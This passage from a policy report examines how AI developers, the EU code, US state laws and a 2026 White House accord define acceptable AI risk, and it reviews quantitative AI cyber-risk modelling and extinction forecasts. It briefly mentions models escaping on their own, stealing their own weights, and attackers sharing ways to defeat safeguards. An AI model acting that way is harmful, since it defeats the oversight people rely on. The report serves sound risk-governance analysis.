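| Best score on each criterion combined | 51% | 28% | 75% |

Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. The researchers found that the companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions.

The difficulty of estimating small probabilities cannot fully explain these scores, though it is a good reason to leave out a precise figure. One criterion asked only for a qualitative tolerance for each risk, which a developer could have met by describing a scenario in words, and the developers had mostly not done that either.

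The authors considered explicit tolerances important partly because companies otherwise set them implicitly through their choice of safeguards. An explicit tolerance also shows when a company relaxes its standards. xAI's draft framework contained a different sort of limit, specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version released in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. Outsiders noticed this only because the draft had stated the thresholds.

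The study has limits. It scored what companies had written, not what they did, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. It rated whether a promise was present and how firm and detailed it was, but not whether it was any good. Its standard came from older industries and was demanding, so a developer that thinks AI risk should be managed differently was bound to score low. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company that came third, write its framework. The study covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before the company dropped its promise to keep risks below acceptable levels.

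Other ratings differ because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which also looked at companies' wider safety practices, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the dangers of advanced technology, grades companies on 33 indicators in six areas. It too ranked DeepMind above Meta, and its highest grade in July 2025 was a C+, for Anthropic.

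Stelling and colleagues also found that no developer had published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios. They calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would reach 75 percent on governance but only 28 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could improve their oversight a great deal by copying one another, but none of the twelve had a well-developed method for setting a risk tolerance.

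## 2024–2026: what governments ask AI developers to state

Most of the twelve developers published their frameworks after promising governments at the Seoul summit that they would. Since then, a European code of practice, three American state laws and a White House accord have added to what governments ask for. They differ in who checks a developer's work and in whether the developer must state an acceptable level of risk, but none sets that level.

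### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to voluntary promises. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations had joined by February 2025.

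The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate safeguards, would be "deemed intolerable". They also promised to explain how they had chosen the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close their models came to the thresholds. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep a risk below its threshold, which is firmer than anything in the later American documents.

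However, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may base them on estimates of risk, a model's capabilities, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it. A company can therefore keep the promise without stating a likelihood, and most did so by choosing capability thresholds.

This freedom let companies respond differently to the same danger. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan of the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, compared the frameworks as they stood in October 2024. If a model could help a science student create a pathogen, Anthropic had committed to halting both development and release until its safeguards were ready, whereas OpenAI had committed only to halting release. Both companies have since rewritten their frameworks, but a company in one country can still accept a risk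 that people in other countries would bear.

The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve" if they explained the changes publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to keep risks at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, and published its reasons. The withdrawal is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop at a threshold, but the Seoul text allows enough change that it is unclear whether Anthropic broke its commitment.

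### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning very capable models whose harms could spread across society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. The code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the law.

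A company that signs the safety and security chapter must define measurable tiers for each risk according to what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It must then justify how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must fix the problem before going ahead, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

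The company must also leave a safety margin to allow for improvements to the model after testing, users who get around the safeguards, and tests that miss abilities. For example, if a tier begins when a model solves 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and earlier tests have underestimated models by up to 15 percentage points, the company could treat a score of 45 percent as reaching the tier. The Code does not set the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate".

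These figures measure ability. To assess the danger itself, the Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words. Its examples include a score such as "moderate" and a combination such as an "unlikely" event with "high" impact. It also gives a numerical format that combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, using letters in place of the numbers.

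Developers may rate risks in words instead of numbers, which makes it difficult to carry out their duty to judge the overall risk. A reactor analyst adds up the frequencies of separate accidents to get the total, but a company that rates four risks as "low" cannot add up those ratings, and the four together might be moderate.

The Code is more demanding about forecasts. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier they have reached so far, and may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. A company could therefore tell the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these duties, the probability that it will reach a dangerous tier in a given year, while describing the danger at that tier only in words.

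CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that companies set their own level of acceptable risk, but that fixing the criteria beforehand prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This limits companies only partly, because they may revise their frameworks as long as they record how and why, and give the AI Office the full new version within five business days. A company could therefore relax a tier, but the regulator would see the change.

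The AI Office also receives a report on each model before its release. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and usually to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The Lewis review had criticized WASH-1400 because outsiders could not follow its calculations. Evaluators with this access could check much of the company's evidence, but only against the company's own standard of acceptable risk.

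Under one provision, a company need not meet the Code's security requirements if its model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a weaker model. But each stronger model released for download reduces the protection other companies must provide, even if the total risk has risen.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

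California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

The figures describe the size of a harm, not how much risk is acceptable. On Farmer's graph, they would mark a point on the horizontal axis but give no frequency on the vertical axis. Suppose one developer accepts a yearly chance of one in 100 that its model will contribute to an incident killing 50 people, and another accepts one in 100,000. Both could use California's definition word for word, although the expected toll is one death every two years for the first developer and one every 2,000 years for the second.

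Only the words "foreseeable and material" in the definition refer to likelihood. A developer might dismiss a one-in-1,000 chance that the people exposed to it might consider material. To set a tolerance, the legislature would have had to add a maximum frequency, such as once in 10,000 years.

The size limit also affects what developers have to look for. According to a legislative analysis by the California Assembly, the harm must come from a single incident. If a model helped kill one person in each of 1,000 separate incidents, the deaths would not meet the definition, but 51 deaths in one incident could. The NRC's 1975 charts had a similar gap because they counted only people who died soon after an accident.

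Still, California has publicly chosen a severity threshold, and it is lower than the one in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. An incident that killed 500 people would fall well within California's definition but below OpenAI's threshold.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of certain assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the news organisation CalMatters. The law firm Davis Polk says that both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish how they approach setting thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer could meet this requirement by describing capability thresholds, as most already did.

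New York amended its RAISE Act so that it uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and requires identical frameworks (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It might use that power to make developers state their thresholds more clearly, but setting a limit on risk would be a much larger step because the law leaves thresholds to developers.

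### Auditing a company's own promises

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws and adding mandatory independent audits. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an outside auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, these maximums equal 0.2 and 0.6 percent of that revenue.

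According to the law firm Akerman, the California and New York laws have no clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its framework, and the audits in the Illinois law address this gap. Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. The auditors will check whether developers follow their own protocols, and the state does not decide which models are acceptable.

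The comparison with securities law is imperfect because an investor who reads about a risky company can decline to buy its shares, but someone who might die in a cyberattack on a hospital cannot opt out of the AI model that made the attack possible. Disclosure protects such people only if officials, courts or customers act on it.

The audits could also discourage precise promises. It is much harder for an auditor to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than a promise to withhold any model that answers more than one in 1,000 dangerous requests. Unless the auditors or the attorney general object to vague wording, developers have a reason to remove specific limits from their frameworks, as xAI did in 2025, before any audit law existed.

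### What the standards leave open

SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they take account of national and international standards. Such standards call for organisations to decide how much risk they will accept, but do not specify an amount.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main international documents. ISO 31000 is a general standard for managing any organisation's risks, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 covers safety. Under both, an organisation should set its criteria for acceptable risk before it assesses a particular risk, then compare the result with those criteria and reduce any risk that fails them. Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a capability threshold is an incomplete criterion under it.

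A companion document, IEC 31010, describes ways to choose the level. One is risk-bearing capacity, the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. This suits a bank deciding how much of its own money to lend. It is a poor guide when other people bear the harm, because a company that could comfortably pay $1 billion in damages could survive an incident that killed 50 members of the public.

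The document also describes the principle of making risks as low as is reasonably practicable. British nuclear regulators use this principle together with published limits, but an AI developer applying it would have to set its own limits.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise prescribes no risk tolerance in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. A developer that consults the standards mentioned in the California law will therefore find that it must choose its own level of risk tolerance. It can also express that level in words, since IEC 31010 allows qualitative estimates, and ISO 31000 warns that numerical scores can mislead if people misuse them.

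Standards bodies have good reason not to set numerical limits themselves, because they write for many kinds of organisations and no single limit could suit both a toy factory and a nuclear plant. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators set figures for their own industry. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI had no equivalent, and that some developers measured risk against their own previous models while others used human performance or competitors' models as the baseline.

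### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of controls. The companies will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and assign an internal team to make sure the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls independently, and a board committee will oversee all of this work.

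The accord's signatories did not commit to any threshold, in words or in numbers. The outside auditors will assess whether controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An auditor could confirm that a filter designed to stop 95 percent of dangerous requests does stop 95 percent, without considering whether the other 5 percent are too many.

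According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government will not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, and the companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes veto publication. Such an auditor might find it hard to report that a control was too weak, especially with no agreed level to measure it against.

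Shared standards could eventually include a common limit, which would reduce the pressure on each company to match its least careful competitor. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify" the steps in law later. But the steps cover how a company supervises itself, so a law that copied them would still not set an acceptable level of risk. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities about 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October.

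### Who sets the level

The table compares these instruments with the NRC's safety goals.

| Instrument | Who sets the acceptable level | Must it be stated? | Must it be a number? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC safety goals, 1986 | The NRC | Yes | Yes, for the health objectives | NRC staff, mainly when judging the rules |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each developer, with government input "as appropriate" | Yes | No | The developer |
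| EU Code, 2025 | Each developer | Yes, in advance | Only the capability tiers must be measurable | The AI Office and outside evaluators |
| California and New York laws | Each developer | The approach to thresholds | No, the law gives only a size of harm | State officials, without regular audits |
| Illinois law, 2026 | Each developer | The approach to thresholds | No | Outside auditors, from 2028 |
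| White House accord, 2026 | Nobody | No | No | Outside auditors, on controls only |

Behrens and Özcan argue that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, public agencies define acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it. They call the arrangement in AI an "inversion" of this one, because AI companies define acceptable risk for themselves and governments examine some of the results.

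The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took public comments on its draft safety goals but never required individual plants to meet the final figures, and Part 53 lets a company propose its own. The NRC can still refuse the proposal and withhold the licence. A developer that follows the EU Code of Practice must send the AI Office its reasoning, but it does not need a licence before release.

The practical argument for letting developers choose is that they know their models best and can revise a threshold within weeks, whereas the NRC took seven years after Three Mile Island to publish its goals. Knowing a model well helps a company estimate a risk, but it doesn't help the company decide whether other people should bear it. Behrens and Özcan call that decision a judgement about trade-offs, and point out that a company's thresholds also reflect its resources, its appetite for risk and the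 competition it faces. They compare the situation with American banking before 2008, when regulators trusted financial firms to manage their own risk and the firms took on too much of it.

Even if a government set a risk limit, the outside access required by the EU Code would still matter, because a limit is not enough without independent information. Aviation had long had a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours when two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people. According to Behrens and Özcan, investigators found that Boeing had not shared critical information about the risks.

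The closest parallel in AI to the NRC's 1981 workshops may be an OECD survey of experts on thresholds for advanced AI, described in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*. After its workshops, the NRC could adopt goals for the plants it regulated, but the OECD does not license AI developers and would need a government to act on what it learned.

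## 2025–2026: first attempts to calculate AI risk

A risk limit is of little use without an estimate to compare with it. Since 2025 a few research groups have tried to estimate AI risk, partly with methods from reactor engineering. SaferAI, which scored the developers' frameworks, has gone furthest, estimating the damage that criminals and hostile states might do in cyberattacks using AI. The best-known estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are forecasters' opinions.

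### From test scores to probabilities

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A high score on a hacking benchmark suggests that a model could help an attacker, but it doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed. SaferAI's researchers tried to quantify that increase with expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting estimates from specialists.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied one step of one attack. They asked how likely a criminal group was to create and install malicious software after tricking its way into a large American company. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25 percent for a group without AI.

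The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with help from a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They had 15 minutes per task to read the material, write down an estimate, discuss it and revise it.

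The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. Two of them had misunderstood what they were estimating, so the researchers excluded their answers. In the remaining estimates, the chance of success was 30 to 35 percent with early-2025 models and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

Much of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. Experts in the first group thought that many criminals lacked technical skill and would gain a lot from a capable model. Those in the second thought that real attacks were much messier than isolated exercises and that few criminals knew how to use a model well. On the second-easiest task, the revised estimates ran from 35 to 45 percent in the first group and from 27 to 28 percent in the second.

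The experts disagreed about what the benchmark exercises show, so more exercises would not settle the matter. The researchers recommended uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without AI.

### Nine kinds of attack

In December 2025 SaferAI extended its modelling from one step of an attack to whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) models nine scenarios, from amateur email fraud to espionage by a leading state. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It measures damage in dollars, although some cyberattacks can also kill people.

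To estimate the chance of success, they split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. They assumed that an attack fails if any necessary step fails, which is equivalent to following one path through an event tree. They considered drawing full attack trees, the cybersecurity version of the reactor analysts' diagrams, but decided against them because every company's network is different and experts would have had to supply too many estimates.

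For each input, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The researchers then sampled at random from these ranges, as Rasmussen's team had done for pumps and valves. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), cites the nuclear industry's use of expert elicitation as a precedent.

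SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to give up to 50 estimates per scenario, with reasons, in each of two rounds, so the researchers used human experts for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the others, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

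For the ransomware scenario, the researchers collected estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The total increase in risk calculated from the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times that calculated from the simulated ones. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but the results for the other eight scenarios could be much higher or lower with human experts.

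The best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios but lowered it for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Another was that they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the researchers had used for attacks without AI. Narrowing a lopsided range can lower its mean even if the best guess stays the same. WASH-1400's medians had posed a similar problem.

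Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact figures for decisions. They published them so that other experts could say which ones they disputed.

### The ransomware scenario in numbers

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In SaferAI's scenario, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and lock their data, and demand money for both. The table gives the estimates without AI assistance.

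| Input | Best estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 0.1% | 43% |
| Damage per successful attack | about $0.8 million | $0.35 million | $1.9 million |

The low and high figures in the last two rows combine the published limits for their components, so they are extreme cases. On the best estimates, ten groups make 2,000 attempts a year, 128 of which succeed and cause about $102 million in damage.

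The estimate of ten groups came from a series of assumptions. The researchers started with about 700 gangs and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks and assumed that 200 of them were groups of about ten people. They then assumed that 40 percent of those groups attacked companies of the right size, that 40 percent of those both stole and locked data, and that 29 percent of those broke in through software flaws. The estimate changes in proportion to each of these percentages.

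The 6.4 percent is the product of the probabilities of success at nine steps. Breaking in has a 60 percent chance of success, running malicious code 50 percent, and gaining administrator privileges 70 percent. The other six range from 65 to 90 percent.

The model multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold change in the number of groups, the number of attempts or the damage per attack changes the total tenfold. With 100 groups instead of ten, the total would rise to about $1 billion a year, and with only one it would fall to $10 million. Raising the chance of success has a limited effect because no probability can exceed 100 percent. Even if every step always succeeded, the total would be $1.6 billion, 16 times the original. Making it certain that the malicious code runs would only double the total, whereas better security software that cut this step from 50 percent to 5 percent would reduce the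 total tenfold.

Hacking benchmarks are therefore most informative about the inputs that can increase least. In the pilot study, the experts' highest estimate, 65 percent, would multiply the damage by 2.6. The damage could grow much more if AI let many more people attempt attacks, but hacking exercises cannot measure how many people will turn to crime.

The inputs also depend on one another. One of the three calculations behind the figure of 200 attempts divided the number of successful attacks per person by an assumed success rate of 10 percent, which gave 350 attempts. With the final rate of 6.4 percent, the same calculation gives about 550, more than the published upper limit. A lower success rate would imply more attempts, so the two changes would partly cancel out.

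The researchers were able to check the ransom payments, which make up only a fifth of the estimated damage. The rest is the cost of recovery. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the people in their scenario, victims would pay about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, recorded $813 million in 2024. Rasmussen's team had no comparable record for meltdowns.

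For attacks using the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' most likely total was $103 million a year, with a 5 percent chance that it was below $9 million and a 5 percent chance that it was above $1.7 billion. For a model that could solve every benchmark task, the most likely total was $196 million, with a corresponding range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The similarity between $102 million and $103 million doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the $102 million is a simple product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose mean is well above it.

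The range for October 2025 spans a factor of about 200. WASH-1400's range for the most probable meltdown release at Peach Bottom spanned a factor of 16, although the Lewis review group thought the study's ranges were too narrow.

### How the inputs differ from a reactor's

Rasmussen's team could borrow failure records from other industries, but records of cyberattacks are incomplete because criminals publish little about their attacks, especially the ones that fail, and companies often keep quiet about being attacked. Sources also define attacks differently. One source that SaferAI consulted counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That is about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people in the business, so the source was probably counting much smaller events, such as individual malicious emails.

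A reactor's design stays mostly the same for decades, whereas developers release new AI models every few months, so a risk estimate for one model can soon go out of date. SaferAI's method partly solves this problem because experts estimate risk at several levels of ability, including levels no model has reached. Analysts can use a new model's benchmark score to find the matching estimate. The best scores in the study were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Now that Astra has reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the study's estimates for the strongest models may be more relevant than those for the models of 2025.

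Unlike faulty pumps, attackers change their methods when defences improve. The Cl0p group, once known for both locking and stealing data, now increasingly just steals it. Ransoms change too, and in one industry survey the average payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. SaferAI did not model how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks, partly because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders would. All nine of its scenarios are deliberate attacks, a kind of risk that the NRC left out of its 1986 safety goals.

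The researchers also left out AI developers' safeguards. They assumed that attackers had full access to a model's abilities because determined users could still get around the protections. They suggested adding the probability of gaining access as another factor. If only one attacker in ten could get past the safeguards, AI's contribution might fall by about 90 percent. But attackers can share a method for defeating a safeguard, which then fails against all of them at once. This would be a common-cause failure on a larger scale than that of the shared generator at Surry.

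A new kind of attack has no past rate to multiply. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant's control system, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and any increase has to be guessed. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that experts find it hard to judge the size and likelihood of rare disasters, which could account for much of the expected harm. They thought decision-makers might prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds a given amount, which WASH-1400 reported for reactors.

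### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment

SaferAI built its scenarios mainly from attacks that already happen. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) instead starts with the AI system. Assessors go through aspects of the system, such as its abilities and knowledge, and sample the hazards each could create. They then trace causes and effects forward from the system to possible harms and backward from a harm to its possible sources. Reactor analysts had used event trees for the forward task and fault trees for the backward one.

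The assessors estimate the likelihood and severity of what they find, using a workbook that guides them and has them document their reasoning. This addresses the Lewis review's complaint that readers could not follow WASH-1400's calculations. The doubt about missing accidents remains, because a sample of hazards can leave out an important one. Where no failure data exist, the probabilities still come from the assessors' judgement.

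Few other researchers have tried this. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that established risk methods were still used comparatively little for advanced AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, names only a small number of publications as the field's foundation. Besides SaferAI's method, it describes one that helps set risk thresholds using a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others.

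### Forecasts of extinction

There are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to calculate a frequency, so researchers have asked people to estimate the risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert estimated about a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster estimated 0.38 percent. The participants had months to persuade one another, but their views changed little.

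Later surveys used different questions, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2,778 researchers, not all asked this question | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% |
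| Study of disagreement, 2024 | Experts worried about AI | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Study of disagreement, 2024 | Sceptics, mostly superforecasters | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

In their 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues also asked some researchers a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI. The median answer was 10 percent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording probably affected the answers by at least a factor of two.

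The Forecasting Research Institute chose the 22 people in the 2024 study because they disagreed, which exaggerates the spread. Even so, their answers differed by a factor of more than 160, which is striking for informed people who discussed the question at length.

The Lewis review had accepted expert judgement in areas where people had experience, such as horse racing. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers became known within months or a few years. That record is some reason to trust their habits of reasoning, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinction.

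### Comparison with the nuclear objective

None of these surveys compared its results with the NRC's safety goals. If the tournament's estimates were spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the experts' 3 percent would be about 3.8 in 10,000 a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would be about 4.9 in 100,000. Since extinction would kill everyone, these would also be each person's yearly risk of dying from it.

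The experts' figure is roughly 800 times the NRC's objective for prompt deaths, which is 5 in 10 million a year, and the superforecasters' is roughly 100 times the objective. To meet it, the chance of extinction by 2100 would have to be no more than about one in 26,000.

Britain's limits give a less extreme result. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of one in 10,000 a year as intolerable. The experts' figure is nearly four times that level. The superforecasters' figure is about half of it, in the range where an operator must keep looking for affordable ways to reduce the risk.

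A modest forecasting error would not close the gap. Even if the superforecasters' estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be ten times the American objective. The comparison does not establish that the true risk exceeds the objective, because the estimates are opinions about an event without precedent, while reactor estimates rest at least partly on measured failure rates.

Spreading the risk evenly across years is also unrealistic. The risk may be close to zero for years and then rise steeply if developers build much more capable systems, so the average does not show how dangerous a particular year is. The figures are medians, whereas the NRC compares means with its objective, and a few very high forecasts would raise the mean and widen the gap. The comparison also ignores the number of people who would die, which was Commissioner Bernthal's complaint about the objective itself.

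Finally, the forecasts cover all AI systems built before 2100, while the NRC applies its objective to one plant at a time. If 100 models each contributed an equal share of the superforecasters' figure, each model's risk would be roughly at the objective, but everyone would still bear the combined risk.

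## 2023–2026: the dispute over stating a number for AI risk

AI developers have generally not published a numerical risk limit, so anyone who wants to judge extinction forecasts against one has to borrow it from nuclear regulators. Since 2023, critics, developers and researchers have argued over whether developers should publish one. Nearly all of them accept that current estimates of AI risk are poor, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to leave the number out or to publish it with its uncertainty.

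### What "unlikely" allows

Soon after Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, criticized the whole approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). Anthropic had written that a model at its third safety level was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world, or to get past simple security measures and steal its own weights. Campos asked whether "unlikely" meant one chance in 10, 100 or 1,000. He found one in 10 and one in 100 alarming, and he doubted that Anthropic could demonstrate a figure below one in 1,000.

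He also complained that nobody could hold a company accountable for calling a disaster "unlikely". If the disaster happens, outsiders cannot tell bad judgement from bad luck. A number would not settle a single case either, but it would help outsiders judge a company over several. Suppose a company releases ten models, says of each that a serious failure is unlikely, and one of them fails. If "unlikely" meant one in 10, the chance of at least one failure was 65 percent, so the failure is unsurprising. If it meant one in 1,000, the chance was 1 percent, and the company probably misjudged its models.

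Campos thought capability thresholds were arbitrary for the same reason. ARC Evals, now called METR, had suggested a threshold at which most people with any life science degree could use a model to develop bioweapons about as well as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether a model that enabled only 10 percent of those people to do this would be acceptable. Answering that requires a limit on the harm itself, such as his example of a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected toll of at least 80,000 deaths. He meant the example only to show the form a limit could take. Because the limit is numerical, people can calculate the expected toll, and most would reject the limit once they had.

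SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that a company implicitly picks a numerical risk tolerance whenever it sets a capability threshold. The paper describes a conversation that SaferAI's staff had often encountered. One person worries about an attack that kills more than a million people. Another puts the chance at about 5 percent with the planned safeguards and, when pressed, calls that acceptable because doing nothing is at least as risky. Better tests might change the 5 percent estimate, but they cannot show whether a 5 percent chance is acceptable.

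The claim that there is always an implicit number goes slightly too far. A company that has never estimated a risk has accepted it, whatever its size, and has no figure to disclose. To state a tolerance, the company would have to make a decision it has so far avoided, which is harder than publishing one it has already made.

Supporters of these policies answered mainly with an argument about timing. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by an advocate who was helping to refine the idea, held that even Anthropic's early policy reduced risk because it made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if the company could not put them in place fast enough. It did not treat voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. *RSPs are pauses done right*, by an Anthropic employee, called enacting good policies a necessary first step. One reader who replied to Campos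 agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but thought that turning them into law would make stricter rules easier to pass later.

Three American states have since made safety frameworks compulsory without setting a limit on risk, though stricter rules may follow. Meanwhile, companies have weakened their own promises, as Campos had feared. He had objected to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company continue despite the danger if it considers itself safer than its rivals, and pointed out that every company thinks of itself this way. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to keep risk at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did.

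### The missing words

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examined the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by early 2025. It appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit best known for warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, but it presents the writers' own views and not the institute's.

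The reviewers added words that they thought the companies had left out. Google DeepMind, for example, described precautions for models that "pose risks of severe harm", and the reviewers inserted "we assess to" before "pose". The edit matters because tests can miss abilities, so a model can pose these risks without being assessed to. None of the five companies had a procedure for estimating the chance that an assessment was wrong.

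They found a sharper inconsistency in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Elsewhere it promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had not evaluated posed a substantial risk, but its lack of understanding of persuasive models was no evidence that their danger was small.

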